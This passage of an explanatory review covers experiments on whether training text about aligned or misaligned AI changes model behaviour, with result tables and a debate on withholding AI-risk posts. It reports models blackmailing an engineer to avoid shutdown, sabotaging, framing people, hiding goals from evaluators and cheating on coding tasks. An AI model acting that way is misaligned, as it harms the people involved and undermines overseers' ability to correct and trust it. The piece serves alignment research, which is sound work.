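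This is good evidence against assuming that removing toxic text always makes an assistant less toxic. But the models were small, the 4chan models were trained on slightly more text in total, and developers do not usually correct models by steering them.

### Filtering out discussion of AI

A model could learn how to behave from descriptions of systems like itself. A base model (a model before post-training) predicts text, so when a prompt identifies it as an AI, it continues the text as the AIs in its training data would. If those AIs mostly lie and seize power, the model may do so too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

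*Alignment Pretraining* describes the first controlled test. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. They changed only the text about AI.

For one model, the researchers removed such text with a blocklist. It dropped any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "large language models". It also dropped documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers adjusted the list until it caught all 230 examples of negative discussion in a hand-labelled set, but this led to many false alarms. One was a podcast transcript, mostly an advertisement for a networking course, in which a guest mentioned genocidal conflict between intelligent species. The list flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents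 and 7.9% of midtraining documents, and the researchers replaced them by repeating other documents.

The researchers trained two other models on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. They started from 2,671 test questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each question, they had language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included news reports, research papers, science fiction and film summaries.

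Each question offers an AI two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own while hiding this from evaluators. The bad option always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. Another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option, before and after post-training:

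| Training text | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The figures after post-training come from tests in which the prompt told the model to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

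Before post-training, the ranking fits the hypothesis. But a model choosing at random between the two options would pick the bad one 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% and the 51% of the model with added bad examples are both closer to chance than to a consistent preference for misbehaviour. On the held-out questions, the added bad examples made no difference.

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions without matching documents. However, these held-out questions were fairly similar to the others, since the same language model wrote them in the same format and they cover similar dangers. When the researchers instead added fiction about friendly AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the effect was much smaller. They suspect that too much of a novel is plot and scenery, or that the original documents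 worked well partly because they resembled the test.

The filter's effect is also hard to interpret because it removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as the bad stories, so the experiment doesn't show that the bad stories were responsible. Filtering added little once a model had the good examples. The rate after post-training was 7% with both filtering and the good examples, and 9% with the good examples alone.

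### The result that runs against the hypothesis

After post-training, the model whose training included documents about misaligned AI throughout chose the bad option 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The lower rate is evidence that such documents don't simply teach a model to misbehave.

The researchers suggest that the model had learned what misalignment looks like, which made it easier to suppress in post-training. Li and colleagues tested the same idea with 4chan posts. The idea doesn't explain why the model's rate of bad choices had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while the share of bad examples in its training data was still the same, and the researchers have no good explanation for that drop.

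The timing of the documents also mattered. When the researchers added 500 million tokens of bad examples only in midtraining, a tenth of the amount used throughout training, the model chose the bad option 67% of the time. When they added the same amount in a short extra stage after midtraining, the rate was 74%. Both rates are far above chance, so the documents can clearly teach a model to prefer the bad option. After post-training, both rates fell to about 42%, which was still higher than the unfiltered model's. Documents about misaligned AI therefore made the finished assistant better or worse depending on when the researchers added them.

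Each version of the training text had only one full training run, so some of these differences may come from chance. The error margins in *Alignment Pretraining* reflect different wordings of the prompt, not different training runs. The post-training was also aimed at other problems, mainly toxic replies and requests for dangerous help.

A comparison with other open models suggests these documents are not essential. OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size trained without them, chose the bad option on 8% of the matched questions under the same prompt, slightly less often than the model trained with the good examples. The two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the documents, but some combination of ordinary pretraining and post-training can evidently produce a rate this low.

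The good examples modestly lowered average scores on seven general benchmarks, from 49% to 45% when the researchers added them throughout training and to 47% when they added them late. They also did not reliably protect the models against later harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four models gave broadly misaligned answers to unrelated questions. By contrast, further training on harmless multiple-choice and coding exercises barely changed how often the models made bad choices.

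### OpenAI's test on a more capable model

Choosing between two written options is very different from working as an agent, and the models in that experiment were too weak for harder tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AI, a second trained on as many about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

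On the multiple-choice questions from the original experiment, the models ranked in the order the hypothesis predicts, but the gaps were smaller and all three chose well much more often. The gaps were even smaller on the held-out questions.

The pattern did not hold in conversation. The researchers used seven tests, including one based on real ChatGPT conversations that tend to produce deception. On five of them, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples did about equally well. The model trained on good examples behaved better on a test of blackmail, while the other behaved better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every test, both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set.

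The three models' average scores did not differ significantly in tests of agents, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Behaviour on most of the conversation tests improved during reinforcement learning, which had a larger effect than which documents a model was trained on.

This is fairly strong evidence that these documents do little to improve a capable model's behavior outside situations like those they describe. OpenAI cautions that using different documents, using more of them, or adding them earlier in training might work better. The results are also evidence against the simplest fear about discussion of misaligned AI, since 340 million tokens of concentrated bad examples did not leave the model worse than the baseline in conversation or as an agent. One possible reason is that documents of either kind make alignment more salient to a model, which makes good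 conduct easier to learn in later training. Another is that they make the model better at detecting when it is being tested.

### Anthropic's stories and advice

Anthropic has reported better results with different text. In 2025, it found that in fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company investigated this in its own models.

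They conclude that Claude 4's safety training had a gap. The training consisted almost entirely of conversations and included no examples of a model using tools on its own. They believe that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

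To change those expectations, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new fiction about AIs that act according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in the test scenarios, though they were not about blackmail. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

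This supports the idea that a model's expectations about AI affect how it behaves. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original problem, which Kutasov and colleagues consider likely, because they added good stories but did not train a model without the bad ones.

They also compared ways of teaching good conduct through example conversations. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

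| Additional training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | 3% |
| Advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last set is the most surprising because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. The model trained on this advice also did best overall in a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training directly on scenarios like the test can improve the test score without improving behaviour much elsewhere.

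The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning in an experiment on a smaller model. Versions trained on the documents started reinforcement learning with better scores and kept their advantage as it continued.

These results may be compatible with OpenAI's, because the experiments differed. Anthropic's documents described the character and principles of a particular assistant, while most of OpenAI's described fictional AIs making one choice. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI used mathematics and code. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since OpenAI used over 20 times as many tokens as Anthropic's first set of stories contained. The results also partly agree, because blackmail was the only conversation test on which OpenAI's good examples clearly beat its bad ones.

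Kutasov and colleagues warn that their scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour and that they lack systematic evidence on how the methods work in larger models. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

### Whether authors should withhold posts about AI risk

Some people who write about AI risk want to keep their posts out of training data, as some news publishers do for other reasons. Under one proposal, forum authors could tick a box to request that crawlers skip a post or to add a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find the page and remove it from their data.

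Supporters of removing discussion of AI worry that stories of misaligned AI shape what a model predicts about its own behavior, and that posts about how companies test and monitor their models teach a model how to escape detection. They argue that each further copy of either kind of idea makes a model more likely to memorize it and to recall it at the wrong moment. A model that had to look up such ideas while working would at least leave a record that a monitor could check.

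Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that discussing future alignment problems has much effect on the first worry. He grants that it changes a base model's expectations but argues that post-training swamps them. In a made-up example, he imagines a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. More discussion of misalignment might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, and post-training pushes far harder in the other direction. In symbols,

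$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} = b - E$$

where $b$ measures how far pretraining favours the bad character and $E$ how strongly post-training favours the good one. If $b = 0$ and $E = 20$, the chance of the bad character is about one in a million. Raising $b$ to 2 makes it four in a million.

The weak point of this argument is $E$. Post-training can distinguish between two characters only if they act differently during training. If a bad character behaves perfectly in every training example and badly elsewhere, $E$ is close to zero, and the same two bits raise the bad character's chance from 50% to 80%. Kutasov and colleagues, who include Hubinger, describe something similar in Claude 4, whose safety training covered conversations but not work with tools. But their remedy was better training and better stories, and it did not require removing anyone's posts.

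Sceptics also point to the amount of text in the experiments. Hu and colleagues, in earlier work at Anthropic, used many millions of tokens of synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. A single author can't write anything like that much. The other experiments are no closer to measuring one post. If a long post has 2,000 tokens, they changed the equivalent of:

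| Experiment | Tokens removed or added | Equivalent in 2,000-token posts |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering discussion of AI from pretraining | about 46 billion | 23 million |
| Adding examples throughout training | 5.5 billion | 2.8 million |
| OpenAI's midtraining | 340 million | 170,000 |
| Anthropic's first set of stories | 14 million | 7,000 |

If every removed token had contributed equally to the filter's 14-point effect on the matched questions, one post would account for less than a millionth of a percentage point. The true figure could be higher or lower, since some of the removed text was irrelevant and the effects of separate texts don't simply add up. These experiments give no reason to expect a measurable effect from one more post about the general danger of misaligned AI, which many other pages discuss.

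The second worry is harder to dismiss because a post that describes a new way to evade a particular monitor may be the only source of that idea, so withholding it could keep the idea out of a model entirely. However, models rarely learn a fact from a single page, and such a post is more likely to matter once other people have quoted and explained it. By then, the author's opt-out would cover only one of the copies. The few hundred documents used in data poisoning all repeat one pattern, whereas ordinary posts about AI risk make conflicting claims and cover the same subject as millions of other pages.

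Opting out does not always keep a page from a model, because some crawlers ignore opt-out requests and a model with a search tool can still read the page after training. Opting out can also remove useful text. Text about AI risk helps models assist with safety research and explain the risks to the public, and it may help a model understand which actions its developers would consider harmful. Removing it could therefore make post-training harder, much as removing toxic text did in the experiment with 4chan posts.

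An author has a better reason to withhold a specific method for evading oversight than a general argument about risk. But keeping the page out of training data is a weak precaution, and it may be safer not to publish the details at all.
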